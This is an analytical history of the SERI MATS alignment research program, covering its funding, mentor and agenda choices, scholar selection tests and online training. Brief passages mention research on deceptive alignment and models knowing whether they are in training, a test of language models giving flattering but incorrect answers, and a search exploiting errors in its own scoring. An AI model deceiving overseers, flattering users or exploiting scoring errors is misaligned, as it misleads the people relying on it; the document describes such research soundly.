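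Some scholars still received funding. Between September 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF made at least seven grants for people to continue their work after SERI MATS or during its extension. These grants add up to $461,480, more than the LTFF had given the organisers to run the second cohort. The largest was $167,480 for a team of four from the program, approved in March 2023, when the higher standard already applied.

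Parikh thought MATS looked after its participants better than most organisations would when running a small internship program for the first time. But an intern at an organisation has a more natural route into a job with a manager, while many MATS scholars relied on LTFF grants for independent work or stayed with the same mentor. The fund's new standard could determine whether these scholars had an income after the program ended.

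## Choosing mentors and research streams

In April 2022 the organisers were preparing for about thirty scholars, who would spend most of the summer on problems from their mentors. Whoever picked the mentors would therefore largely decide what research the program supported. Later counts are slightly more exact than Kidd's recollections. MATS's *Summer 2022* gives 31 scholars and seven mentors for the second cohort, one mentor more than the organisers had announced. Its *Winter 2023* gives 58 scholars and 17 mentors for the third.

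### The argument of April 2022

In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers had two aims that were hard to combine. They wanted to support many research agendas, so that these wouldn't all fail for the same reason. But because mentors' time was scarce, they also wanted a "mentor-centered" program, in which each mentor could run a stream (the group of scholars working on that mentor's agenda) more or less as they liked, and leave at any time. The organisers had few ways to change the mix of agendas once mentors had accepted, so they had to consider variety when deciding whom to invite.

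### What the terms meant for mentors and scholars

For the third cohort, Kidd and colleagues expected mentors to meet scholars for one or two hours a week. The average mentor had between three and four scholars. If mentors met each scholar separately, they would have spent between 27 and 55 hours in meetings over the eight-week research phase, or about one full working week, not counting messages and reading drafts. That is a significant but not enormous amount of time for a busy researcher. In 2022, the program may have been limited more by the number of people with an agenda worth teaching than by the hours those people had available.

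Letting mentors withdraw when something urgent came up made it easier for them to agree, because they risked very little. But this moved the risk to the scholars, who would be travelling to Berkeley to work with one particular person, and the organisers didn't explain what would happen to a scholar whose mentor left.

A reader of *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* on the EA Forum worried that the second cohort's trial period might deter cautious undergraduates from applying. Scholars would spend two weeks on a trial project with one mentor and go on to Berkeley only "assuming all goes well", and these students couldn't risk having their summer plans fall through. The reader compared this to PhD programs that admit students to a single lab, where a student who doesn't fit has to quickly find another place. The reader suggested two or three shorter trials with different mentors,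 like the rotations in other PhD programs, or guaranteeing unmatched scholars some paid work, such as writing distillations.

The reader did think the existing format was fine if more than 90% of scholars continued, few people would suit more than one project, and two weeks was a much better test than one. The organisers published no figures that would settle whether these conditions held. However, rotations would have taken a lot of mentor time. With 31 scholars and seven mentors, each mentor had four or five people to try out, and three rounds of trials would have raised that to about 13. The offer of paid distillation work would have reassured applicants while taking much less of the mentors' time.

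Starting on the mentor's agenda makes sense for a beginner because choosing a good question is one of the hardest parts of research, and a mentor can spot mistakes much faster in a familiar area. But scholars may pick up the mentor's assumptions along with the methods, and then struggle to produce the original agendas the organisers hoped for.

In April the organisers wanted scholars to work on the mentor's agenda "for the first few months", which would have covered the whole summer program. By October they still wanted mentors to choose the initial direction, but by default scholars were supposed to develop their own as the program went on. Applicants could also propose an agenda without a mentor, although the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

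### The mentors and their agendas

The organisers announced six mentors for the second cohort and 17 for the third. The table also shows which of them reappeared in *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, the call for the next program.

| Announced for | Mentors |
|---|---|
| Second cohort only | Leo Gao, Alex Gray |
| Second and third cohorts | Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes |
| Second and third cohorts and summer 2023 | Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth |
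| Third cohort only | Andrew Critch, Rebecca Gorman, Vanessa Kosoy, Richard Ngo, Quintin Pope, Nate Soares |
| Third cohort and summer 2023 | Jesse Clifton, Owain Evans, Vivek Hebbar, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Neel Nanda, Alex Turner |

Eight of the 17 mentors were missing from the summer 2023 list. Some may have chosen to leave, and others may have been unavailable. Kosoy rejoined at the last moment for winter 2023–24.

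Four of the best-known agendas were mainly theoretical. Hubinger's grew out of his work on deception. MATS's *AI Evaluations*, a later description of his stream, lists three interests: deceptive alignment, conditioning predictive models, and situational awareness in language models. Conditioning a predictive model means getting useful work from a system that only makes predictions, by carefully choosing what it predicts. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training.

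Wentworth was working on his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds share their basic concepts. If it is true, researchers might be able to find a human concept inside an AI system and use it to specify what the system should aim for.

Kosoy works on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that would let someone prove what a proposed AI system would do under stated assumptions. In her note *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, she reported that one of her scholars from the third cohort had since taken a long-term position working on the agenda.

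Armstrong worked on how an AI should apply human values in situations its trainers had not anticipated. An AI learns what people want from a limited set of examples, and several goals may fit those examples equally well. He wanted systems to detect when those goals call for different actions, and to extend the right one to new situations.

The other three worked more directly with existing models. Nanda's subject was mechanistic interpretability, though his approach has changed since then. MATS's *Summer 2026* calls his current approach "pragmatic" because he starts with the gaps between where the field is now and where it should be when AGI arrives, then chooses research to address them.

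Turner studied how training gives a system its goals, and suspected that a trained system has many, each active in particular contexts. His scholars looked for such goals inside a maze-solving network, and tried to steer language models by directly changing their internal activity.

Barnes worked on testing whether AI models have dangerous abilities. In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, she distinguished cheap, automatic tests from those that take a team of researchers months of probing. She also distinguished tests for early signs of abilities expected in future models from tests of a model that exists now or will soon.

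### Would the agendas fail independently?

These agendas use quite different methods. Nanda can work out what a network computes whether or not Wentworth is right about concepts, and Barnes can go on testing models even if Kosoy's mathematics turns out to be intractable. A program with all seven is much less exposed to a single bad idea than the pilot was with Hubinger alone.

The 17 mentors had 14 agendas if three pairs are each counted once. Soares and Hebbar ran one stream on "consequentialist cognition", Turner and Pope had jointly developed their theory of goals, and Armstrong and Gorman had co-founded the company Aligned AI.

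The mentors' shared beliefs are a bigger problem. Most of them moved in the same small circle, and many published on the same two websites. They broadly agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that technical research by a few people could help prevent this. If they were wrong about the research, perhaps because AI companies would have no reason to adopt the findings, then good results in theory, interpretability and testing might all fail to help for the same reason.

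Adding agendas does less to reduce the chance that they all fail when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that each agenda has a 90% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 53% with six agendas and 17% with 17. Now suppose that all the agendas depend on one assumption, which has an even chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, they all fail, and if it is right, each has an 80% chance of failing independently. Each agenda still has a 90% chance of failing overall, but the chance that they all fail is now 63% with six agendas and 51% with 17, and it can't drop below 50% however many mentors join.

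So the organisers had a good reason to support several agendas, but adding more agendas from the same circle would help less than one would expect from the number of mentors. Variety is also hard to keep. Rocket and colleagues found that 52% of scholars' presentations in winter 2023–24 featured interpretability. If interpretability had turned out to be a dead end, a large part of that cohort's work would have been too.

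### How Kidd picked the mentors

Kidd chose the mentors for the second cohort. He told Into AI Safety that he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him while he was a scholar, or who were "hanging around" the Lightcone offices in Berkeley, where he was spending his time in early 2022. Gray was one of the mentors he knew from the offices. After the program, he thought this had been "a very arbitrary way" to determine the future of AI safety.

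This was probably a reasonable way to start, because the program had run only one small pilot and its organisers needed researchers who would trust them with part of their summer. Kidd had also spent months reading this research, so his taste had some basis. But both of his methods favoured people who were already visible to him. Someone with a promising agenda who worked in a university department far from Berkeley, published in journals and had never visited Lightcone had little chance of an invitation. Choosing mentors this way can produce a portfolio of agendas that share assumptions, even if nobody intends it.

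What worried Kidd was how quickly the program was growing, because it might push a small field in the wrong direction.

### The objection to growing fast

Kidd remembers two points from a memo that was going around at the time, "Against current mass movement building". The first was that bringing in many people who don't yet understand the subject could dilute a young field, because they would publish bad ideas and the public would pick them up. The second was that there were "massive founder effects", meaning that the research directions people emphasise early on may dominate for years. He had disagreements with the first point, but the second changed how he chose mentors.

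He replied to this kind of criticism in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, posted around the time of the summer 2023 applications. In the comments, he explained that MATS was growing quickly because, since summer 2022, it had been trying to "parallelize" the field as far as was prudent, getting many people to work on different problems at once. If advanced AI were a long way off, slower and more careful research by fewer people would make more sense. The case for growth therefore depended partly on the MATS leaders' forecast that it was fairly close.

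The post itself addressed three worries, one of which was that the field had too few jobs for the people it was training. Kidd answered that three alumni had already started teams or organisations that could hire others: Hebbar's team at MIRI, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. He expected more funders to arrive as interest in AI grew. He also thought two months was sometimes too short to recognise a promising researcher, which was why MATS offered extensions. He still counted alumni who went back to universities or companies as successes if they did more alignment work there or gained skills that would get them hired later.

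Three new organisations are a lot for a program that had trained fewer than 100 people, but small teams can't employ most of a cohort. And if returning to an ordinary job can count as a success, it is hard to say what would count as failure. Hebbar's case is better evidence for the organisers' approach. Kidd listed him among the alumni, and the organisers had announced him as a mentor for the third cohort, so he had apparently gone from scholar to mentor within a year. The organisers hoped to increase the supply of mentors in this way.

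Another worry was that the program would train people who went on to make AI more capable rather than safer. Kidd pointed out that the median scholar was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. Most would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety groups and websites, paid much less than an industry internship, and required applicants to answer difficult questions about AI safety.

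He also estimated that one more median scholar working on safety would outweigh five to ten more median capabilities researchers, since many of the latter did "pointless stuff like image generation". Even if a cohort produced between one and five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, he expected the rest to do far more good. By his figures, if five people in a cohort of 60 went into capabilities research, the other 55 would outweigh at least 275 capabilities researchers.

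But Kidd gave no evidence for the ratio, and it compared median researchers, while MATS was trying to select exceptional ones. In 2026 Kidd said MATS had always picked the best applicants rather than those it could improve the most. An exceptional researcher who moved to capabilities work could speed it up much more than a median one, and a handful of such people might account for most of the harm. The estimate would have to compare the best people on both sides, which is much harder.

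Advertising inside the AI safety community helps to keep out people who only want a career in AI, which is one of the dangers the memo describes, but it also brings in people who have read the same things as the mentors. This made the agendas a little more likely to fail together.

The last worry was that scholars would defer to their mentors and stop examining important assumptions. Kidd's rule for them was "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without simply adopting the mentor's conclusions. MATS had several ways of encouraging this:

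- A month into the in-person phase, scholars wrote a research plan that named the threat they were addressing and explained how their project would help.
- Scholars usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups.
- Seminars presented opposing views of alignment.
- Several scholars had switched mentors during the program when their interests diverged.

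These are sensible measures, but nobody tested whether they worked. A scholar could fill in a research plan with the mentor's own account of the threat. Thomas Larsen, who worked with Wentworth in the second cohort and Soares in the third, gave a favourable account of MATS. He said that without the program he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a branch of Kosoy's agenda, because he liked the mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. Afterwards he felt he had a much deeper view of the problem. He went on to work at MIRI, Soares's organisation, so his view may have come partly from his mentor. That doesn't make it wrong, since months of good supervision would be expected to influence what someone believes.

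Kidd said little about founder effects in the post. Encouraging scholars to disagree with their mentors doesn't help much if the choice of mentors has already excluded the agenda they would have found more convincing.

### The mentor selection committee

To counter founder effects, Kidd stopped relying on his own judgement. He generally believed in the wisdom of crowds, and thought a crowd of people who had long considered the question might do even better. He and his colleagues listed such experts and asked them which researchers the program should work with. They then contacted those researchers and others, and asked the experts to judge the researchers' applications.

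This took time to become a formal process. MATS dates its independent advisory board to the winter 2024–25 program, two years after the third cohort. It isn't clear how many people Kidd consulted before he chose the 17.

Filan and Kidd described in *MATS mentor selection* how the board worked that winter. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, ran mentor selection for MATS at the time. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 joined. Researchers applied to be mentors, and the advisors rated them from 1 to 10, mostly rating applicants in their own fields. The median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It also accepted one late applicant, partly because they were "very prominent" in the field.

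The numbers were much larger for summer 2026. Kidd told Into AI Safety that 275 people had applied to be mentors, 30 advisors had reviewed them, and MATS had to reject about 80%. It accepted the top 10% automatically and cut roughly the bottom 40%. About half of the accepted mentors came from the group in between. To choose from this group, MATS used earlier ratings for people who had mentored before, and otherwise looked at what would complete its portfolio, including a number of "moonshot bets" on neglected agendas.

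If these percentages are right, MATS took about 55 mentors. It chose roughly 28 on the advisors' ratings alone, and staff chose the other 27 from nearly 140 candidates rated in the middle. It seems wise that the committee limited the staff's judgement without replacing it, because experts who each favour their own field won't necessarily produce a balanced program.

Mentors were evidently no longer as scarce as they had been in 2022, and MATS could find more than it had room for. Kidd still calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, but he thinks at least 100 of the prospective mentors MATS turns away are good enough, and he has passed their names to other programs.

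Kidd calls the arrangement a "chain of trust". MATS trusts the advisors to pick mentors, and the mentors to pick scholars. Each decision goes to people who know more about it than the staff do. But if the advisors all overlook something, they may choose mentors who overlook it too, and those mentors will tend to prefer applicants who think as they do.

The makeup of the 2024–25 board gives some reason for concern, because six of the 12 advisors worked on interpretability and only one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, which is close to what the founders had meant by alignment theory. Filan and Kidd acknowledged that the sample might be biased, and gave extra weight to specialists when choosing mentors in neglected areas. Still, the board doesn't seem to have favoured interpretability researchers, who made up 28% of the applicants but 18% of the accepted mentors.

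Readers also objected that MATS kept the advisors' names secret. One argued that outsiders could not check the process from totals by field alone, and that naming the advisors would make them accountable. MATS replied that anonymity allowed honest ratings, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that most peer review in the history of science had not been anonymous. MATS later published 10 of the 12 names, leaving out the advisors who preferred not to appear.

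At least two of the ten had been in the third cohort, Nanda as a mentor and Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, as a scholar. Clifton, another of the 17 mentors, joined the board for the following program. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. The advisors were well qualified. But Kidd had wanted a committee because the first choices might shape the field for too long, and now some people from those early cohorts were helping to choose the next mentors.

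MATS has since taken back some of the control it gave to mentors. Each stream used to review its own applicants, but in summer 2026 MATS moved to a central review of about 2,200 applications.

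## Selecting scholars

For the second cohort, the organisers stopped relying on nominations and let anyone apply. They published *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* on 27 April and asked for applications by 15 May. Applications consisted mainly of written answers to selection questions, which each mentor set separately.

The ideal applicant had done technical research in a field such as machine learning, mathematics, physics or neuroscience, was strongly motivated to work on alignment, and knew roughly what AGI Safety Fundamentals taught. Many people fit that description, so selection depended mostly on applicants' answers to the mentors' questions. The organisers had asked each mentor for questions "sufficient to select candidates they would be happy to mentor". People could apply to several mentors but had to answer each mentor's questions.

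The organisers moved the application deadline to 22 May but still planned to send results by 27 May, which left five days to read the applications. One applicant complained in the comments to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that 27 May had ended everywhere in the world and there was still no news, then edited the comment to say that an acceptance letter had just arrived. Training began on 6 June, so successful applicants had little more than a week to rearrange their summer.

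### What changed for the third cohort

The next round gave people more time. Applications opened on 24 September 2022 and closed on 24 October, with decisions due on 2 November, five days before training began. Kidd and colleagues also changed what they were looking for:

- They now preferred research experience at postgraduate level.
- They hoped that applicants would be motivated "particularly on longtermist grounds", meaning by concern for the far future.
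- They asked for a résumé and assessed prior research along with the written answers.
- They let people apply with their own research proposals instead of joining a mentor's stream.

Looking at past research makes selection less dependent on a single piece of writing. But the organisers believed that a lack of mentors, peers and money was holding back many capable people, and such people will usually have less research to show. The organisers seem to have been aware of this problem, because they encouraged people who didn't meet all the criteria to apply, and added that several past scholars had applied "without strong expectations" and been accepted.

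They also warned that the questions could be "quite hard" and that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several streams. Each stream would still judge its applicants independently.

The organisers don't seem to have published the number of applicants for either of these two rounds, so the acceptance rates for 2022 are unknown. The earliest known rate is for summer 2023, when MATS admitted 69 of 461 applicants, or 15%, to the training phase. That figure is a poor guide to 2022 because by summer 2023 MATS was advertising more widely, including on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd wrote that he expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, though few had yet come from those sources.

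### What the mentors asked

Kidd said on Into AI Safety that MATS had never had a uniform selection process, because mentors needed different things. The summer 2023 applications, for example, included very different tests.

One mentor asked applicants to run an experiment on language models trained with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people like. Applicants spent two to four hours writing questions that such models would probably give friendly but incorrect answers to. They then recorded themselves for another two to four hours while they tested models on the questions and plotted how the results changed with model size. They earned extra credit if the larger models did worse. The recording let the mentor see how an applicant worked, which a finished graph would not show.

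For another question, applicants had to try to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, spending about ten hours and at most 20, to keep the comparison fair. The mentor didn't expect them to solve the problem, to have a background in the field, or even to feel they knew what they were doing. This matches the test that Kidd attributed to Neel Nanda and called an extreme example. Kidd thought it took a lot of effort but was extremely good at finding very good people, although he gave no figures.

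The third question, which needed no computer, asked whether "Bayesian expected utility maximizer" is a "True Name" for a generally powerful intelligence, and why. A Bayesian expected utility maximiser is an idealised agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and takes the action with the best expected result. "True Name" is John Wentworth's term for a mathematical definition that captures a concept well enough to still hold when a powerful system optimises for it.

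### Working through the diamond problem

Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar set at least three problems for applicants to their stream in the third cohort. Martín Soto published answers to two of them on 12 and 22 November, describing both as expanded versions of his application. Decisions were due before then, so Soares and Hebbar had judged earlier versions. *Martín Soto CV* lists him as a MATS scholar from winter 2022 to spring 2023, so he was admitted to the program, but it doesn't name his stream, and it isn't clear that these answers got him in.

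His answer to problem 2 takes up a puzzle that MIRI researchers had posed years before. They asked how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. Diamond is much easier to define than human values, and with unlimited computing power nobody has to worry about efficiency. If researchers still can't solve the problem, they don't know how to point an AI at any goal in the outside world.

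Much of the difficulty is that the designers have to define diamond in terms the AI uses. Suppose they define it as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, and the AI then discovers that a theory without atoms describes the world better. The AI needs some way to find diamond in the new theory, or its goal no longer refers to anything. Researchers call this the ontology identification problem.

Soto proposed to avoid designing the AI by hand, and to search for it:

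1. Physicists write a simulator based on the best available laws of physics. They give it rough facts, such as the number of people on Earth, and exact readings from sensors. The computer runs every plausible early universe and discards any that contradict these facts.
2. The computer then considers every possible state of a supercomputer's memory. For each one, it simulates the future in which people switch that machine on, and measures how much diamond results.
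3. It repeats the test in many slightly altered universes and averages the scores. A machine that relies on a lucky detail of one universe will do badly, while one that can adapt to its surroundings will do well.
4. People build the machine with the highest score.

He then looked for flaws. To predict the future, the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is circular. Soto suggested sealing the computer in a box that exchanges almost no information with the outside, and leaving its contents out of the simulation until the box opens. He also worried that an intelligent agent inside one of the simulated universes might try to influence the search. It could do this only by raising its universe's diamond score, which would be harmless if the score were accurate. If the score were even slightly wrong, a search this large would strongly favor outcomes that exploit the error.

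His answer is weakest on ontology identification. If the simulator can't model anything smaller than a molecule, it has no direct way to recognise diamond. Soto suggested adding a rough model of atoms wherever there is a lot of carbon, or recognising diamond by its large-scale properties, but called this only a partial solution. In effect, the physicists have to work out what counts as diamond before the search begins, and how to do that is much of the puzzle. He gave the whole scheme no more than a 15% chance of working.

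An answer like this shows a mentor that the applicant has followed a long argument through, noticed where it might break, and been honest about how likely it is to fail. A mentor can also learn from an answer that doesn't work, which is helpful when nobody has a solution. But the answer doesn't show whether the applicant can write code.

### Explaining someone else's proposal

Soto's answer to problem 3 is closer to the first cohort's distillations. It explains PreDCA, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out whom it should help. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance, the proposal's three stages.

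The AI first lists every agent that could have prevented it from existing. This includes the person who switched it on, and possibly that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. It then narrows the list to its human user, for example by looking for agents whose actions affect it very quickly. Finally, it infers the user's goals from what they did before the AI existed, so it can't get an easier goal by changing the user's mind. It prefers simple explanations of this behaviour. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of fruit and vegetables, the AI should conclude that she wants red things, rather than those four items in that order.

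Soto added his objections the next day, in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. One was that the AI's test for which programs are running in the world can fail. The AI needs this test because it treats agents as programs, and it works by checking whether the world would look different if a program gave a different output. Soto imagined one program that tries to prove a formal system consistent and another that tries to prove it inconsistent. At most one can succeed, so either one's output is evidence about the other's. If only one is running, hypothetically changing the other's output still changes the world, so the AI can't tell which one is running. He said Kosoy had already recognised this problem, but doubted that anyone could fix it without substantially changing her framework.

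More generally, he worried that PreDCA might only move the danger elsewhere. The AI must search through a vast number of hypotheses about the world. Some of these could mislead it about who its user is, and the plan for removing them was still rough.

Kosoy replied in the comments. Like the posts of December 2021, an answer of this kind is quick for a mentor to check.

### Why reject strong applicants?

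The organisers would rather lose a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentor time was scarce. Every test leads to both kinds of mistake, and a program can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 applicants are strong, meaning they would do good research if admitted, and 80 are weak. With a lower bar, 90% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones pass the test. With a higher bar, 60% of the strong and 5% of the weak pass. Each admitted scholar takes 12 hours of a mentor's time, or an hour and a half a week for eight weeks.

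| Invented example | Lower bar | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants admitted | 18 | 12 |
| Weak applicants admitted | 24 | 4 |
| Total admitted | 42 | 16 |
| Mentor hours | 504 | 192 |
| Mentor hours per strong scholar | 28 | 16 |

The higher bar loses six good researchers and saves 312 hours of the mentors' time, or 52 hours for each researcher lost. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time the mentors have. If they can supervise only 16 people, the lower bar is clearly worse, because choosing 16 at random from the 42 who passed it would give about seven strong scholars, compared with 12 under the higher bar. But if the mentors have 504 hours and no better use for them, the lower bar is better.

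The rule therefore made sense for a program with too few mentors, and makes less sense as mentors become easier to find. It also depends on rejected applicants having another chance. The organisers told people who missed the summer program that they could apply again in the winter, but a mentor can't get back the hours spent on a scholar who was never going to do useful research.

MATS later gave another reason for setting difficult tests. It believed that a few exceptional people would account for most of the program's impact, so it needed to distinguish very good applicants from good ones. That is a reason to ask hard questions, but not necessarily to set a high bar. If a few people matter that much, rejecting one of them is the worst mistake the program can make, and a test that rejects 40% of strong applicants might reject some of the best ones too. A high bar is safe only if the very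 best applicants are much more likely to clear it than the merely strong ones.

It's hard to know how many strong applicants the program rejected in 2022. A program can see which of the people it admitted did badly, but it would have to follow the careers of those it rejected to find out which of them were strong. There is no sign that the organisers did this for 2022.

Kidd has a related reason for picking the strongest applicants over those who would improve the most. He wants people who can soon lead research or mentor others, because they increase the number of newcomers the field can take on. But the strongest applicants are also those who would most likely have succeeded without MATS, so the program's effect on them may be smaller than their later success suggests.

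### The research sprint as a second filter

The two-week research sprint gave mentors another chance to judge people before inviting them to Berkeley. During a trial project, mentors can see how someone responds to criticism and what they do when their first idea fails, which they can't see in a written answer. The scholar also finds out what the mentor is like.

Scholars probably published some of what they wrote during the sprint. Four posts linking to the second cohort's call, including *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories (for SERI MATS)*, appeared within about seven hours of each other, just after the sprint ended. The last two went up around midnight in California at the end of Sunday 17 July, which suggests a shared deadline.

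A program can set a lower bar for its first filter if it adds a second one. In the invented example, suppose that all 42 people who cleared the lower bar took part in a sprint, which used three mentor hours each, and that the mentors then kept 16 of the 18 strong scholars and 4 of the 24 weak ones. The program would use 366 mentor hours in total and keep four more strong scholars than with the higher bar, at about 44 extra hours each. Lowering the bar without a sprint took 52 extra hours for each additional strong scholar, so the sprint uses less mentor time to find them, but it costs more money. At the second cohort's rate of $6,000 per person for the training and sprint, the program would spend $132,000 on the 22 people it didn't keep.

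The organisers haven't said how many people they turned away after the July 2022 sprint, so it is unclear how strict this filter was in practice. At least one stream in the third cohort used a similar filter. Jay Bailey went through Nanda's training in mechanistic interpretability that winter and wasn't selected for the in-person phase. He still described the training as a great way to test his fit for the field, and said it had helped him plan what to do next.

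In summer 2023, 60 of the 69 trainees continued to the research phase. Most of the other nine were with two mentors who had told their trainees the odds of continuing before they started. This partly addresses the reader's worry that an uncertain place would put off cautious students, since those trainees could decide whether the risk was worth taking.

Nanda made the trial a much larger part of his selection process. In a later call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he asked for about 12 hours of research. He planned to take roughly the top 32 people into five weeks of paid online work, ending with a two-week sprint in pairs, and then to keep about eight.

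### What the process cost applicants

The pilot had paid people while Hubinger tested them, but from 2022 the hardest test was unpaid. If all 100 applicants in the invented example spent ten hours on their answers, they would do 1,000 hours of unpaid work so that the program could decide how to use 192 hours of mentor time. The 84 who did not meet the higher bar would do 840 of those hours. Some of that time would be useful to the applicants, because working on a research problem is a good way to find out whether you like research. But people with demanding jobs or small children would find it harder to free up ten hours, and financial insecurity was one of the barriers the program was supposed to remove.

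Difficult questions can also put off people who would have done well. MATS has acknowledged this about its later rounds, but considered more accurate judgements worth losing some good applicants. The scholars who applied in 2022 without expecting much give some reason to doubt this, since people like them might be the first to give up when they see a hard question.

Applicants who already knew a mentor's work also had an advantage. Someone who had followed MIRI's writing would immediately recognise the diamond puzzle and know which answers had failed. Mentors should want this to some extent, because a scholar with eight weeks can't spend most of them catching up. The questions were public, so anyone with enough time could prepare. But an excellent physicist who had just discovered alignment might look worse than a weaker applicant who had been reading about it for two years.

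Standards differed widely between streams too. In summer 2023, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and one mentor accepted nobody because no application was good enough. A rejection was therefore weak evidence of an applicant's general ability. Some variation is sensible when mentors need different skills, but some of it may be arbitrary. MATS introduced a central review in summer 2026, which made this easier to study. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, an analysis of that round, compares each stream's ranking of applicants with a common score. It suggests that when a stream disagrees with the score, the mentors may have noticed something the score misses, or their ranking may be mostly noise.

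### Still not strict enough

After three rounds of open applications, the organisers' first lesson in their review of the summer 2023 program was that they still needed to filter applicants better. They thought that some scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that they could have seen this from the application. Mentors were more positive. When MATS asked how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing, they gave at least 7 out of 10 for 94% of scholars. The mentors may have been generous to people they had chosen and worked with for months, or the organisers may have had a higher standard, since they were also thinking about who else could have had the place.

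Some streams needed better programmers, but testing applicants' skills took mentors a lot of effort. For winter 2023–24, MATS hired an outside organisation to assess the software engineering skills of applicants to streams that ran machine learning experiments. MATS also added a section on personal fit to each mentor's description, so that applicants who wanted close supervision could avoid the more hands-off mentors.

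## Online training and the months in Berkeley

Scholars in the second cohort started at home on 6 June 2022. According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, each scholar would spend about ten hours a week for four weeks reading online about one research agenda and taking part in group discussions. They would then try out a project with a mentor in a research sprint from 4 to 15 July. If that went well, they would move to Berkeley to do research from 25 July to 16 September.

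*Dane Sherburn*, a later MATS page about one of its alumni, gives five weeks online and eight in Berkeley for that summer, while the plan had six weeks online, counting the sprint. Several scholars posted their work the weekend after the sprint was due to end, so the sprint probably finished on time. The training may have started a week late, or MATS may have miscounted.

Kidd and colleagues scheduled six weeks of online training for the third cohort, at 10 to 20 hours a week. This came to 60 to 120 hours, compared with 40 hours of reading and discussion in the summer. The training was to run from 7 November 2022 to either 14 or 16 December (their call gives both dates). The call also mentions an undated online sprint, which may have been part of the training. Scholars then worked in Berkeley for 40 hours a week from 3 January to 24 February 2023.

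### Six weeks with John Wentworth

Rohan, a participant in Wentworth's stream in the third cohort, wrote the fullest account of the online training, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, which covers each day. The group met four days a week on Gather Town, a website where people move characters around a virtual room and talk to whoever is nearby. The 24 workshops usually lasted about an hour each, so they took up between a fifth and two fifths of the advertised hours. The rest was for reading and homework.

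Teaching a group also used Wentworth's time efficiently. If he had spent the same 24 hours on weekly one-hour individual meetings, he could have taught only four people.

At the start of the first week, scholars paired up, found something about alignment they disagreed on, discussed it for ten minutes, and then had to find a new disagreement with a new partner. The next day they built "game trees". One person listed proposals for aligning AI, the others wrote down how each would fail, and the first person tried to fix the proposals. Rohan noticed that he had few views of his own to argue from. When the group repeated the exercise in the fifth week, they looked for failures that recurred across proposals. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints" and thinks researchers have to address them directly.

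Another exercise asked scholars to imagine a computer on a USB stick that could finish any program within microseconds, and to write a program for it that did something useful for alignment, such as finding the goal of a mesa-optimizer inside a neural network. They could leave parts of the program blank if they explained what each part was supposed to do. As in the diamond problem that Soares and Hebbar set their applicants, running time doesn't matter, so the blanks show which parts nobody knows how to write. Rohan couldn't think of a way to start, so he never reached the obstacles he was supposed to notice.

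For the last exercise of the week, Wentworth set up a toy car track as a curved ramp on a table at home. Groups had to tell him where to put a cup on the floor so that a ball rolling off the ramp would land in it. They could ask for any measurements, and the aim was to succeed on the first try. Rohan thought this one was fun.

#### Experiments and writing

Experiment week was much harder. Scholars trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. Near a minimum, moving the parameters a distance *d* along an eigenvector raises the loss by roughly ½λ*d*², where λ is the matching eigenvalue. If many eigenvalues are close to zero, the network sits in a broad "basin", where its parameters can change a lot without raising the loss much.

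The next day, scholars read the abstracts of published experiments and suggested how each might fail to measure what it was meant to. Then they went back to their own results and tried to work out what they had measured. Rohan and some of the others didn't get far with either the calculation or the interpretation. He concluded that he might need to get better at this kind of work to do good alignment research.

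In writing week, scholars did something like the first cohort's distillations. They practised reading technical material with a concrete example in mind, starting with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem implies that any continuous function from a disk to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A reader might picture rotating the disk, which leaves the centre in place. Each scholar then chose a mathematical topic slightly beyond their understanding, learned it and drafted an explanation. A partner read the draft and described what they pictured, so that the writer could compare it with what they had meant to convey. Rohan found this useful, but he spent most of the week learning about transformers, the networks behind language models, and didn't finish writing. The last session, on how to open a post, fell on Thanksgiving, and he missed it.

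#### Theory and plans

In the fourth week, groups tried to define the intuitive idea of an agent's boundary mathematically. Andrew Critch, another mentor, had argued that theories of rational choice lacked this concept. It might be useful for safety, because an AI that respected the boundaries of people and institutions would not interfere with the things they care about. The groups wrote definitions, looked for mistakes in them, and asked what would go wrong if someone relied on them heavily. Rohan had never thought of trying this and was surprised by how easily interesting ideas came.

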